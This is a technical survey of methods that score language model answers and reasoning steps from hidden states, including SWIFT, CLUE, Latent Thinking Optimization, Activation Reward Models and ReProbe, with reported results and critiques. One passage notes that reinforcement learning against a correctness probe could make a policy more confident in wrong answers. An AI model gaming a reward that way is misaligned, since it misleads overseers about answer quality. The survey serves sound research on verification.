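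In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) applied a probe to the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model began its answer. The probe's direction is the difference between the average state for questions the model went on to answer correctly and the average for those it got wrong. The method is close to P(IK), the trained estimate of whether a model will know an answer, but it leaves the model unchanged. The probe performed as well when trained on about 2,560 trivia questions as on the full training set of more than 48,000.

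The table compares the probe with a text classifier trained on OpenAI embeddings of the questions and with the model's own stated confidence. The AUCs are averaged over six models. The probe and the classifier were trained only on TriviaQA.

| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
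| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On trivia, the text classifier did slightly better than the probe, so a question's wording helps a lot in predicting whether a model will get it right. The probe did better than the classifier on new factual subjects and simple arithmetic. It failed on GSM8K, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.60 for the six models.

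Those earlier probes were trained on trivia and failed to transfer to mathematics. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained question-only probes on mathematics and got AUCs above 0.7 for several models. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the probe scored 0.79 when predicting whether greedy answers were correct, compared with 0.67 for a predictor using only question length. But for the smaller, general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, length alone scored 0.73 and the linear probe 0.68.

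Longer reasoning made success harder to predict with a linear probe. Between GPT-OSS-20B's low and high reasoning settings, the model's accuracy rose from 86.6 to 92.0 percent, while the probe's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. An MLP probe still reached 0.76 at the high setting. Lugoloobi and colleagues also found that hidden states predicted a competition problem's difficulty for people better than they predicted the model's own success rate.

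If these probes mostly detect difficulty, another model's hidden states should work almost as well. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this with three models of similar size and found that they usually did. The models agreed on which questions they could answer about 80 percent of the time for facts and 75 percent for mathematics, so one model's success was a good predictor of another's. Where the models disagreed, a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5 percent on factual questions but none in mathematics.

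A question-only probe gives every answer to a question the same score, so its within-question AUC is exactly 0.5, which makes it a natural baseline.

### Correctness or confidence

Even a probe that ranks answers to the same question may be measuring the model's confidence instead of correctness. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues noticed that questions to which a model replied "I don't know" had especially low scores, and suggested that their direction could also be a confidence direction. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to recognise different patterns of error on trivia. The probes could identify questions that a model usually answered correctly, with AUCs of 0.81 to 0.88. They were much worse, with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.67, at identifying questions to which it kept giving the same wrong answer, an error that majority voting can't correct.

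Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the two explanations using cases where they conflict. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered questions about mathematics and film actors, then said whether they believed their own answers. Lu paired one right and one wrong answer to each question, which rules out question difficulty as an explanation, and kept the pairs where the model was confident in its verdicts on both answers. These pairs included right answers the model had rejected and wrong answers it had endorsed.

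Lu fitted a direction to the correctness labels in one subject and tested it on the conflicting cases in the other, where the model had rejected a right answer or endorsed a wrong one. A correctness detector should rank the rejected right answers higher, but in all eight tests the direction tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers higher, with AUCs of 0.567 to 0.874 for that order. The hidden states came from the end of the answer, before the model had seen the request for a verdict. A further analysis separated the part of the signal associated with the verdict from the part associated with correctness, and gave similar results after controlling for the answer's length and probability.

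These tests use only cases where the model misjudged its own answer, so they don't measure the probes' accuracy on ordinary answers, where the model's verdict usually matches whether the answer is correct. Lu also tested simple differences between averages, not probes trained for a particular task. Even so, using a probe like this as a reward would be risky, because reinforcement learning could raise its score by making the policy more confident in its wrong answers.

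## Choosing among sampled answers with hidden-state scores, 2025

In 2025, four research groups published ways to score a language model's finished answers from its internal activations. Such a score is worth using for best-of-N selection only if it ranks answers to the same question well and beats majority voting, which needs no labels or access to the model.

### SWIFT

Guo, Yang and colleagues introduced SWIFT (Simple Weighted Intrinsic Feedback Technique) in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (May 2025). To check whether a linear method could work, they first averaged Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states over the tokens of each solution to a MATH problem, compressed the average to 50 numbers, and fitted a linear classifier to predict whether the solution was correct. The classifier was about 80 percent accurate at every layer.

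SWIFT itself uses every layer at every token. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers plus an embedding layer, each with 4,096 numbers, so joining them gives a vector hₜ of 135,168 numbers for token t. Two linear formulas turn this vector into a reward and a gate, which sets how much the token counts:

rₜ = w·hₜ + b

gₜ = σ(v·hₜ + c)

The score for the whole answer is the average of the token rewards, weighted by the gates:

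R = Σₜ gₜrₜ / Σₜ gₜ

Suppose an answer has three tokens with rewards of 0.2, −0.5 and 3.0 and gates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The weighted rewards add up to 2.67 and the gates to 1.1, so R is 2.67/1.1, or about 2.43. A plain average of the rewards would be 0.9. Removing the gates lowered SWIFT's average accuracy on MATH from 57.5 to 54.8 percent.

For Llama-3.1-8B, SWIFT's weights w and v and its two constants total about 270,000 parameters. That is less than 0.005 percent of the size of the reward models Guo and colleagues used for comparison, which have roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters.

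The saving in labels is much smaller. For each dataset and policy, the researchers sampled eight answers to each of 6,000 questions and labelled all 48,000 by checking the final answer. Accuracy was still rising at that number of labels. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B was trained on 80,000 pairs, about three times as many answers, but those pairs cover many subjects and work with any policy.

The next table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly with best-of-N, averaged over three policies with 3 to 8 billion parameters and over N = 4, 16 and 64. The "published" column is for whichever of six existing reward models had the best average on that dataset. The "fine-tuned" column is for EurusRM-7B, one of the six, after further training on the same data as SWIFT.

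| Test set | Published | Fine-tuned | SWIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 52.9 | 51.1 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K | 85.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| AQuA-RAT (multiple-choice algebra) | 70.2 | 67.9 | 72.8 |
| Code comprehension | 62.4 | 63.7 | 71.7 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 73.8 | 77.8 | 80.8 |
| CoinFlip (tracking a coin) | 72.0 | 93.2 | 93.3 |

The published models had not trained on these policies' answers, and on some tasks that explains most of SWIFT's lead. On CoinFlip, further training raised EurusRM-7B from 72.0 to 93.2 percent, almost level with SWIFT. SWIFT kept a clear lead on MATH, AQuA-RAT and code. However, to save computation, the researchers fine-tuned EurusRM-7B with LoRA, which trains only a small add-on to the weights. Full fine-tuning might have narrowed the gap.

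With some published reward models, choosing from more answers made the results worse. Ministral-8B got 56.6 percent of the AQuA-RAT questions right with a single answer. When the original EurusRM-7B chose from 4, 16 and 64 answers, accuracy fell to 48.4, 34.6 and 27.2 percent. When SWIFT chose from the same numbers of answers, accuracy was 75.2, 75.8 and 78.0 percent.

Guo and colleagues did not compare SWIFT with majority voting. Their results show that SWIFT can replace a much larger reward model on a task that has labels, but not that either is worth using instead of majority voting.

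In the scored examples the researchers print, the tokens with the largest effect include digits, mathematical symbols, words such as "answer" and "boxed", and the marker that ends the model's turn. This fits Orgad and colleagues' finding that probes work best at the exact answer. It could also mean that SWIFT learned partly to reject unfinished answers. The researchers cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, and an answer cut off before its conclusion has no end marker and usually no boxed result.

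SWIFT did not need to read every layer. A version for Llama-3.1-8B that used only layers 16, 24, 28 and 32 averaged 74.5 percent on the three mathematics datasets, compared with 74.6 percent for the full version. Another version used only the logits, which some commercial services have exposed while keeping hidden states private. It averaged 52.8 percent on MATH, almost the same as the best published reward model but 4.7 points below ordinary SWIFT. The researchers tested this version on the same three open models, not on a commercial one.

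Guo and colleagues also tried two ways of combining SWIFT with an ordinary reward model. Scaled averaging rescales each method's scores to run from 0 to 1 across the N answers, then averages each answer's two scores. Rank selection assigns each answer the worse of its two ranks and picks the answer with the lowest number. If SWIFT ranks answer A first and the reward model ranks it fourth, while both rank answer B second, rank selection picks B. Combining the two methods improved accuracy further on GSM8K and AQuA-RAT but not significantly on MATH, where SWIFT was already well ahead. Guo and colleagues think the two kinds of model catch different errors. However, the combination requires running the large reward model on every answer, which SWIFT was meant to avoid.

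### CLUE

Liang, Li and colleagues published CLUE (Clustering and Experience-based Verification) in October 2025. CLUE only takes averages, whereas SWIFT learns its weights by gradient descent. CLUE applies to reasoning models, which write their thinking between two markers before they answer.

1. Record the hidden states of all layers at the marker that opens the thinking block and at the marker that closes it.
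2. Subtract the opening states from the closing ones. The result, the activation delta, has one vector per layer. The subtraction is meant to remove the effect of the prompt and leave the change that the reasoning caused.
3. Average the deltas of many correct solutions to get a success centroid, and those of many incorrect solutions to get a failure centroid.
4. For a new solution, measure the distance between its delta and each centroid at every layer, and average over the layers. Call the solution correct if the success centroid is closer.

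To rank several solutions to one problem, CLUE uses only the distance to the success centroid and puts the closest first.

In a two-dimensional example, a model has one layer and two numbers in each hidden state. Two correct solutions have deltas of (3, 0) and (5, 2), so the success centroid is (4, 1). Two incorrect solutions have deltas of (0, 2) and (2, 4), so the failure centroid is (1, 3). A new solution starts at (1, 2) and ends at (4, 4), so its delta is (3, 2). Its distance is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 to the success centroid and √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.24 to the failure centroid, so CLUE classifies it as correct. The table adds two more solutions.

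| Solution | Delta | Distance to success | Distance to failure | Verdict | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 2) | 1.41 | 2.24 | Correct | 1 |
| B | (2, 2) | 2.24 | 1.41 | Incorrect | 2 |
| C | (7, 1) | 3.00 | 6.32 | Correct | 3 |

The ranking puts B above C even though CLUE classifies B as incorrect and C as correct. The ranking uses only the distance from the successes, and C is far from them, though it is much further from the failures. Ranking by the difference between the two distances would put C first.

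Liang and colleagues call the method training-free and non-parametric, but it still needs labeled solutions to older competition problems, 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect for each model. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, the two centroids also contain 262,144 numbers in total, about as many as SWIFT has weights.

The researchers compared CLUE's verdicts with those of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, which judged each solution from its text. On AIME 2024 solutions by Nemotron-1.5B, a small reasoning model, CLUE was right 80.9 percent of the time. GPT-4o was right 58.6 percent of the time when given only the text after the thinking block, and 47.5 percent when given the full text. On solutions by the stronger Polaris-4B, CLUE was right 81.1 percent of the time, and GPT-4o's better result was 80.1 percent. But 79.2 percent of Polaris-4B's solutions were correct,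 so approving all of them would have been nearly as accurate.

For ranking, each model wrote 64 solutions to every problem. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. "CLUE vote" is a majority vote among the 16 solutions closest to the success centroid. DeepConf ranks solutions by the model's confidence in its own tokens. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model and test | Average solution | Majority of 64 | DeepConf | CLUE's top choice | CLUE vote |
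|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 45.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 35.0 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| Nemotron-1.5B, GPQA | 41.9 | 44.4 | 40.2 | 46.5 | 44.4 |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2024 | 79.2 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 80.0 |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2025 | 75.4 | 80.0 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| Polaris-4B, GPQA | 55.2 | 56.6 | 55.7 | 52.5 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 87.1 | 90.0 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
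| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 75.8 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek-8B, GPQA | 54.9 | 61.1 | 62.1 | 56.6 | 62.6 |

CLUE's top choice beat the majority vote in four rows, tied in two and lost in three. On GPQA with Polaris-4B, it was worse than a random pick. The vote among the 16 solutions CLUE ranked highest beat the full vote in seven rows and never did worse, so CLUE seems more useful for removing bad solutions than for finding the single best one. Most of the gains are small. Each AIME test has 30 problems, so the largest gain, from 56.7 to 70.0 percent, is four more problems.

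Solution length, unlike question difficulty, might explain these gains, because wrong solutions tend to be longer. Liang and colleagues did not compare CLUE with simply choosing shorter solutions.

They also used one model to judge another's solutions by passing the text through the judging model and reading its hidden states. They concluded that models trained by reinforcement learning separate correct from incorrect solutions more cleanly than models trained to imitate good solutions, because reinforcement learning also penalises incorrect ones. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. On AIME 2024, using Nemotron-1.5B as the judge raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-7B, an imitation-trained model, from 76.7 to 80.0 percent, a difference of one problem. Using Polaris-4B as the judge gave Qwen3-4B 83.3 percent, compared with 80.0 percent using its own hidden states, which is also a difference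 of one problem.

On WebInstruct-verified, a mixed set of questions that includes physics, law and finance, CLUE's verdicts were right only about 60 percent of the time, even with new centroids computed from that dataset. GPT-4o did worse, at 54.0 and 48.1 percent for the two models tested.

*Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the version published at the ACL conference in July 2026, makes a more limited claim than the original. The original abstract described correctness as a "geometrically separable signature" in the hidden states. The new abstract refers to "measurable geometric differences" and restricts the method to tasks with a reliable way to tell success from failure.

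### Latent Thinking Optimization

Huginn-3.5B is an unusual language model that reasons in hidden states instead of words. It runs the same block of layers repeatedly, 32 times by default, before it produces text. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (Du, Dong and Ning, 2025) calls the hidden states after each pass a latent thought. The process starts from random noise, so running it again from the start can produce different latent thoughts and a different answer.

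In September 2025 the researchers introduced a classifier that reads the whole series of latent thoughts. It averages each thought over the answer's tokens, which leaves 32 vectors, and passes these through a two-layer transformer that outputs the probability r that the answer is right. To get labels, they sampled five answers to each training problem, or 50 for MBPP, a small set of Python exercises. The classifier is as wide as Huginn, with hidden states of 5,280 numbers, which implies roughly 600 million weights, more than 2,000 times as many as SWIFT has.

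Latent Thinking Optimization (LTO) then chooses an answer in four steps.

1. Sample 20 series of latent thoughts and score each one. Call the highest score r_max.
2. Pick one of the 20 at random.
3. Accept it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β).
4. If it is rejected, return to step 2.

If three candidates score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and β is 0.1, their acceptance probabilities are 1, 0.37 and 0.002, so LTO chooses them about 73, 27 and 0.2 percent of the time. In general, a candidate's chance of being chosen is proportional to exp(r/β). The best policy under a KL penalty uses the same weighting, but over all possible answers instead of 20 samples. As β approaches zero, the rule becomes best-of-N.

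Du and colleagues keep β above zero because the classifier makes mistakes, and always taking the highest-scoring answer would exploit them. They report gains over a single answer for β from 0.001 to 0.1. At 0.001, an answer scoring just 0.01 below the top one has an acceptance probability of about 0.00005, so the method is almost the same as best-of-N. Their main tables don't include best-of-N with the same classifier, so it's hard to say whether the randomness helps.

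They also prove that LTO's expected accuracy is within √(4ε/β) of what it would be with a perfect classifier, where ε is the largest error in any score. They argue that ε is small because the classifier's AUC is high, but a single confident mistake pushes ε close to 1, whatever the AUC. Even if ε and β are both 0.1, the bound is 2, which is useless because two accuracies can't differ by more than 1.

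The classifier's AUC was 0.987 on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems. Of the 1,000 test problems, Huginn got 486 right in all 20 samples, 454 wrong in all 20, and 60 right in some samples and wrong in others. Nearly all of the AUC could therefore come from recognising which problems Huginn can solve. Choosing a correct answer whenever one was sampled would give 54.6 percent accuracy, against 51.7 for a single sample. LTO reached 53.8, most of the available improvement, so the classifier must also have learned something about individual answers.

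With 16 passes instead of 32, more problems (136) had both correct and incorrect sampled answers, so the choice among samples mattered more often. Huginn's accuracy with one sample fell slightly, to 50.3 percent, but its accuracy with LTO rose to 56.0 percent.

Du and colleagues applied the method to ordinary language models by treating the layers as successive steps and each layer's hidden states as the latent thought for that step. To make the hidden states vary between samples, they put a different worked example before the question each time. The table shows some of the results for both kinds of model.

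| Model and test | Single answer | Majority vote | LTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-3.5B, GSM8K | 32.6 | 33.3 | 38.5 |
| Huginn-3.5B, CommonsenseQA | 50.0 | 50.4 | 51.7 |
| Huginn-3.5B, MBPP | 27.8 | 28.8 | 29.9 |
| Llama-2-13B, GSM8K | 30.6 | 41.7 | 53.4 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 36.8 | 52.9 | 56.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 78.4 | 80.1 | 85.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 26.7 | 33.5 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 55.2 | 55.5 | 61.9 |
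| Qwen3-4B, GPQA | 34.7 | 36.8 | 49.0 |

LTO beat majority voting in every comparison, often by more on the ordinary models than on Huginn. On Huginn, a majority vote weighted by the classifier's scores came within a point of LTO on all five datasets, so most of the benefit there came from the classifier rather than the sampling rule.

The classifiers also worked across subjects to some extent. One trained on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, still improved Huginn's results in mathematics, and one trained on all the datasets together did about as well as the specialised ones.

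Du and colleagues did not test a text-based reward model. They say verifiers for written reasoning may not work on Huginn, which is reasonable because Huginn doesn't reason in words. But the ordinary models write text that such a verifier could score, so a comparison was possible there.

### Activation Reward Models

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (July 2025) addresses what to do when developers find a fault in a reward model, such as a preference for long answers, and want to correct it with a few dozen examples. The method works on attention heads, the separate units that make up each layer's attention.

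It starts with up to 130 examples, each of which asks the model to judge an answer by some criterion and supplies the correct verdict. The program records every head's output at the last token of the input and averages it over the examples. A search of 600 steps then finds a set of heads for which these averages are most useful. To score a new answer, the program asks whether the answer meets the criterion, replaces the chosen heads' outputs with the stored averages, and takes the probability of the word "Yes":

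score = P("Yes" | question and answer, chosen heads set to their averages)

Activation Reward Models are a borderline case of hidden-state scoring because the score is an ordinary token probability, like P(True), rather than the output of a probe. Token probabilities are also computed from the top-layer hidden state. Activation Reward Models change the hidden state and keep the model's existing direction for "Yes", whereas a probe learns a new direction and leaves the hidden state unchanged.

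Steering raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on RewardBench from 50.1 to 77.2 percent when the "Yes" probability was used to rate answers. RewardBench tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, so guessing gives about 50 percent. Asking the same model directly which answer was better gave 72.0 percent, and LoRA fine-tuning on 130 examples gave 73.6. Steering with only twelve examples gave 76.1. GPT-4o scored 87.6.

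The paper also introduces PreferenceHack, a benchmark in which the wrong answer has an attractive but irrelevant feature. In one part, that feature is greater length. Asked directly, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose correctly only 1.4 percent of the time, and GPT-4o 3.9 percent. After steering with 80 examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy rose to 78.4 percent. But the examples had the same bias as the test, so a rule that always picks the shorter answer would do very well on both. The result shows that the method can quickly correct a known bias, but not that it resists unnoticed ones. With another model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the method scored 49.2 percent on this part, no better than guessing.

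All these tests compare two given answers. The paper suggests using the scores for best-of-N but reports no such experiment, so it is unknown how they would perform against a majority vote.

### Costs and requirements

The table compares what it takes to set up each method and then use it.

| Method | Labelled data | What is fitted | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT | 48,000 answers per dataset | 180,000 to 300,000 weights | Two dot products per token |
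| CLUE | 20,000 solutions | Two centroids | One distance |
| LTO on Huginn | About 19,000 to 177,000 answers per dataset | Roughly 600 million weights | A two-layer transformer on 32 vectors |
| Activation Reward Models | Up to 130 examples | Average head outputs and a list of heads | A full pass through a 7-billion-parameter model |

SWIFT on Llama-3.1-8B needs about 270,000 multiplications to score a token. A reward model with 8 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 30,000 times as many. LTO's classifier is far larger than SWIFT, but it is also fast because it processes only one averaged vector per step. For Llama-3-8B, scoring an answer took 0.016 seconds or less, while generating one took between 3 and 22 seconds. Activation Reward Models save no computation compared with a language model acting as a judge, since both must process the whole answer.

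These ratios overstate the practical saving, because the policy still has to write all the answers. A reward model uses about as much computation to read a token as a policy of the same size uses to write one. When the two are the same size, replacing the reward model with a probe therefore cuts total computation by at most about half, however small the probe. The saving in time is smaller, because a reward model can read all the tokens of an answer at once, while the policy must write them one by one. Savings are larger when the policy is much smaller than the reward model.

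A more recent comparison suggests that a score that takes less compute doesn't have to be worse. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) trained a small MLP probe on 10,000 automatically checked solutions and used it to weight votes among 64 solutions. It compared this with weighting by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a strong process reward model that reads the text. With Qwen3-4B as the policy, weighting by the process reward model raised accuracy over an unweighted vote only from 86.7 to 87.5 percent on AIME 2025, and from 65.0 to 67.5 percent on HMMT, another mathematics competition. Weighting by the probe did better than both on every benchmark and model tested, by up to 4.2 points over the process reward model.

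All four methods need access to the model's internals, so for most commercial models, only the companies that run them can use these methods. SWIFT's logit version loosens this requirement a little. Liang and colleagues tried passing the text through an open model and reading that model's hidden states instead. This works with text from any source, but the extra pass uses up most of the compute saved.

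The scores are also specific to one model. Guo and colleagues note that SWIFT needs separate training for each model, but they consider the extra work negligible. Fitting 270,000 weights does take little compute, but someone must first generate 48,000 answers with the new model and have a way to check them. CLUE and LTO also require answers from the new model and a way to check them. Activation Reward Models can reuse their old examples, since these don't have to be the model's own answers, but the program must repeat the averaging and the search for heads.

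None of the four groups tested a score built for one version of a model on a slightly updated version. This matters for best-of-N only when a new version comes out, but it matters throughout reinforcement learning because every update changes the policy.

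## Scoring single reasoning steps from hidden states, 2025 and 2026

Process reward models (PRMs) can guide a search through unfinished solutions, but they require running a second language model, often with 7 billion parameters or more. In 2025 and 2026, several groups trained probes to score steps from the hidden states that the policy already computes as it writes.

*TrajSelector* (2025) describes a design halfway between a probe and a PRM. It passes the policy's hidden state at the last token of each step to a tiny language model with a score head, then pools the step scores to choose among finished solutions. *ReProbe* (November 2025) uses no second language model.

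### How ReProbe scores a step

Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *ReProbe*, tried two kinds of input. One version of their probe reads the hidden states of all layers at every token of the step. The other reads how much attention each token pays to the five tokens before it, along with the logits of the most likely next tokens. The rest of the probe is the same in both versions:

1. A linear layer compresses each token's input to 512 numbers.
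2. One small transformer layer combines information from the different tokens in the step.
3. The probe averages the resulting vectors over the step's tokens.
4. A two-layer network turns the average into a probability that the step is correct.

The language model stays frozen. Ni and colleagues report that the probe has under 10 million parameters, while the PRMs they tested have 1.5 to 8 billion. The probe figure seems too low for the hidden-state version. Their main policy, Qwen3-8B, has 36 layers with 4,096 numbers each, and compressing all of these numbers to 512 in a single linear layer would take about 75 million weights. Even at that size, the probe would be about one-hundredth the size of the largest PRMs.

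The training data were about 32,000 solutions to 10,800 problems from PRM800K, the set of step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected. A language model, either DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-8B itself, judged each step correct or incorrect based on whether it was sound and relevant, so the labels measure validity rather than value. Ni and colleagues call the labeling by Qwen3-8B self-supervised, but the judge was also given the correct answer, so both options need problems with known answers. DeepSeek-R1's labels matched human labels on 95 percent of about 17,000 steps.

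### Finding wrong steps

Ni and colleagues used PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve, to measure how well each scorer found wrong steps. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong steps that the scorer flags. A perfect scorer gets 1, and a random one gets roughly the share of steps that are wrong. A random scorer therefore gets a higher score in planning, where about half of Qwen3-8B's steps are wrong, than in mathematics.

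The table averages results from three mathematics tests and five tests of planning and general knowledge. The two Qwen PRMs were the strongest of the eight that Ni and colleagues tested. The first was trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels, and the second on a larger set of automatically generated labels. All the PRMs and probes in the table were trained mainly or only on mathematics.

| Scorer | Mathematics | Other subjects |
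|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.129 | 0.368 |
| P(True) | 0.132 | 0.404 |
| Qwen PRM, human labels | 0.500 | 0.594 |
| Qwen PRM, automatic labels | 0.514 | 0.595 |
| ReProbe, hidden states, DeepSeek-R1's labels | 0.488 | 0.639 |
| ReProbe, hidden states, Qwen3-8B's labels | 0.498 | 0.667 |
| ReProbe, attention and logits, Qwen3-8B's labels | 0.461 | 0.618 |

The hidden-state probes nearly matched the best PRMs in mathematics and beat them elsewhere. Ni and colleagues used some examples from two of the five other tests to decide which version of the probe to keep during training, so those two tests were not entirely new to the probes. They did not use the three planning tests this way, and the probe with Qwen3-8B's labels beat every PRM on all three, by 0.04 to 0.07.

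DeepSeek-R1 also supplied the test labels, so a probe trained on its judgments might have scored higher by learning its mistakes. That can't explain the probes' lead over the PRMs, since the probe trained on Qwen3-8B's judgments did better. The probes still had an advantage because they learned from Qwen3-8B's own solutions, while the PRMs had trained on other models' solutions.

The results were less favourable when models reasoned in their ordinary thinking mode, without instructions to write numbered steps. Ni and colleagues treated each sentence as a step and trained new probes. With Qwen3-32B, the probe averaged 0.631 in mathematics, against 0.748 for the best PRM. Most of the gap came from GSM8K, the grade-school problems, where the probe scored 0.535 and the PRM 0.930. In other subjects the probe was slightly ahead, with 0.558 against 0.532. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the probe was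 slightly ahead in both mathematics and the other subjects.

On Qwen3-8B, replacing ReProbe with a linear probe that scored single tokens lowered the average PR-AUC by 0.124. About half of that loss came from scoring tokens instead of whole steps, since a transformer probe that scored tokens lost 0.060. The rest suggests that the transformer layer does useful computation of its own. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks showed that a larger probe's success is weaker evidence about what the hidden states already contain. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) applies a stricter standard to step probes, accepting that a probe uses information in the hidden states only if its results meet a stated margin.

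### ReProbe in best-of-N and beam search

Ni and colleagues then used the scores to solve problems. For best-of-N, Qwen3-8B wrote ten solutions to each problem, or five for planning problems. For beam search, the model wrote five possible next steps for each of five unfinished solutions. The scorer rated the 25 candidates, and the search continued with the best five.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The beam-search averages for other subjects leave out one of the planning tests, so they are not comparable with the best-of-N averages.

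| Scorer | Best-of-N, mathematics | Best-of-N, other | Beam search, mathematics | Beam search, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one solution) | 87.4 | 43.3 | – | – |
| Qwen PRM, human labels | 88.1 | 44.7 | 88.5 | 59.0 |
| Qwen PRM, automatic labels | 89.2 | 44.8 | 92.4 | 54.4 |
| Hidden states, Qwen3-8B's labels | 89.7 | 45.8 | 90.7 | 60.0 |
| Hidden states, DeepSeek-R1's labels | 87.6 | 46.4 | 93.7 | 63.7 |
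| Attention, Qwen3-8B's labels | 88.5 | 46.5 | 93.6 | 61.9 |
| Attention, DeepSeek-R1's labels | 89.0 | 47.1 | 84.7 | 58.9 |

In best-of-N, the probes did about as well as the PRMs in mathematics and one to two points better elsewhere. None of the scorers came close to perfect selection from the same solutions, which would have solved 98.8 percent of the mathematics problems and 56.1 percent of the others. Majority voting is also competitive on problems with short answers. It reached 97.6 percent on GSM8K, compared with 96.1 percent for both hidden-state probes, but the probes beat it by about 1.5 to 4.5 points on the two general-knowledge tests.

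The differences were larger with beam search. Search guided by the best probe solved 76.6 percent of problems across all seven tests, compared with 71.6 percent for the better PRM. But results for the four versions of the probe ranged from 70.0 to 76.6 percent, with no clear pattern. Using DeepSeek-R1's labels improved results for the version that read hidden states but worsened them for the one that read attention. Comparing the best of four probes with a PRM therefore somewhat overstates how well the probes did.

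Ni and colleagues report best-of-N results in thinking mode only for Qwen3-1.7B. The probe raised accuracy from 52.8 to 60.6 percent, but choosing the solution with the highest probability did equally well, and the best process reward model reached 63.0 percent.

### Labels from the final answer

ReProbe needs a judge to mark every step. *Hidden States as Early Signals* avoids this by giving each step the label of the whole solution. If a solution has nine sound steps and a mistake in the tenth that makes the final answer wrong, all ten are labeled incorrect. The probe trained on these labels is a two-layer network that reads the language model's last layer at the end of each step.

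The labels are poor evidence that a step is valid, but they are suitable for estimating value. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) proves that training a similar probe on such labels with binary cross-entropy recovers the true values if the probe can represent them.

*Hidden States as Early Signals* uses the scores to decide which of 64 parallel solutions to abandon. The GPU must store information about every token of every unfinished solution, and when its memory fills up, ordinary software pauses some of them. In one test, waiting took about 40 percent of the total time. The new method instead deletes the solution with the lowest average step score so far, then takes a weighted vote among the remaining solutions.

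On a set of difficult competition problems, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 57.9 percent with an ordinary majority vote to 64.2 percent and cut the time per problem from 2,055 to 856 seconds. The gain in accuracy is better evidence for the probe than the gain in speed, because deleting solutions at random would also free memory. As with CLUE, solution length may account for part of the probe's accuracy.

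### Temporal-difference errors

A value estimate measures how promising a partial solution is, so a reasoning step can be scored by how much it changes the estimate. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) built a step scorer on this idea in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*.

Their value probe follows the design in *The LLM Already Knows* (2025), which trained a probe by temporal-difference learning to estimate how difficult a model finds a question. If Vₜ is the estimate after t tokens and r is the final reward, the temporal-difference error is

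δₜ = Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ before the end, and δ_T = r − V_T at the end

Training minimizes the sum of the squared errors. RE-Control uses the same rule to train its value network. Xu and colleagues also multiply the next estimate by a discount factor of 0.99999, which is close enough to 1 to ignore here.

The same calculation works for whole paragraphs. Suppose the value is 0.6 at the start of a solution, 0.8 after the first paragraph, 0.3 after the second and 0.4 after the third. The second paragraph lowers the value from 0.8 to 0.3, so its error is −0.5. It probably contains a mistake, or at least an unpromising choice. The errors for the three paragraphs are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1, which add up to −0.2, the final value minus the initial one. This always happens without discounting, because every value in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

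(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (V_T − V_T₋₁) = V_T − V₀

Adding up the errors therefore doesn't help in choosing among finished solutions to the same problem, because they all have the same initial value and the sum ranks them exactly as the final value does. The individual errors are more useful for finding where a solution went wrong.

### Value neurons

Xu and colleagues tested how many of the numbers in a hidden state the value probe needs. They summed the absolute values of each number's weights in the probe's first layer, then removed the numbers with the smallest sums without retraining the probe. Even with 99 percent of the numbers removed, the AUC for predicting a correct answer from the probe's estimate at the end of the prompt hardly changed. In Qwen2.5-7B, that leaves about 36 of the 3,584 numbers in each hidden state.

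Xu and colleagues call the 1 percent of hidden-state positions left after pruning "value neurons", after brain cells that represent how valuable something is. They caution that the name describes only a similar role, since a trained probe selected these positions. The pruning result shows that this small set is enough to make the prediction, but not that the information exists only there. The other 99 percent might work equally well, and testing that would require training a new probe on them.

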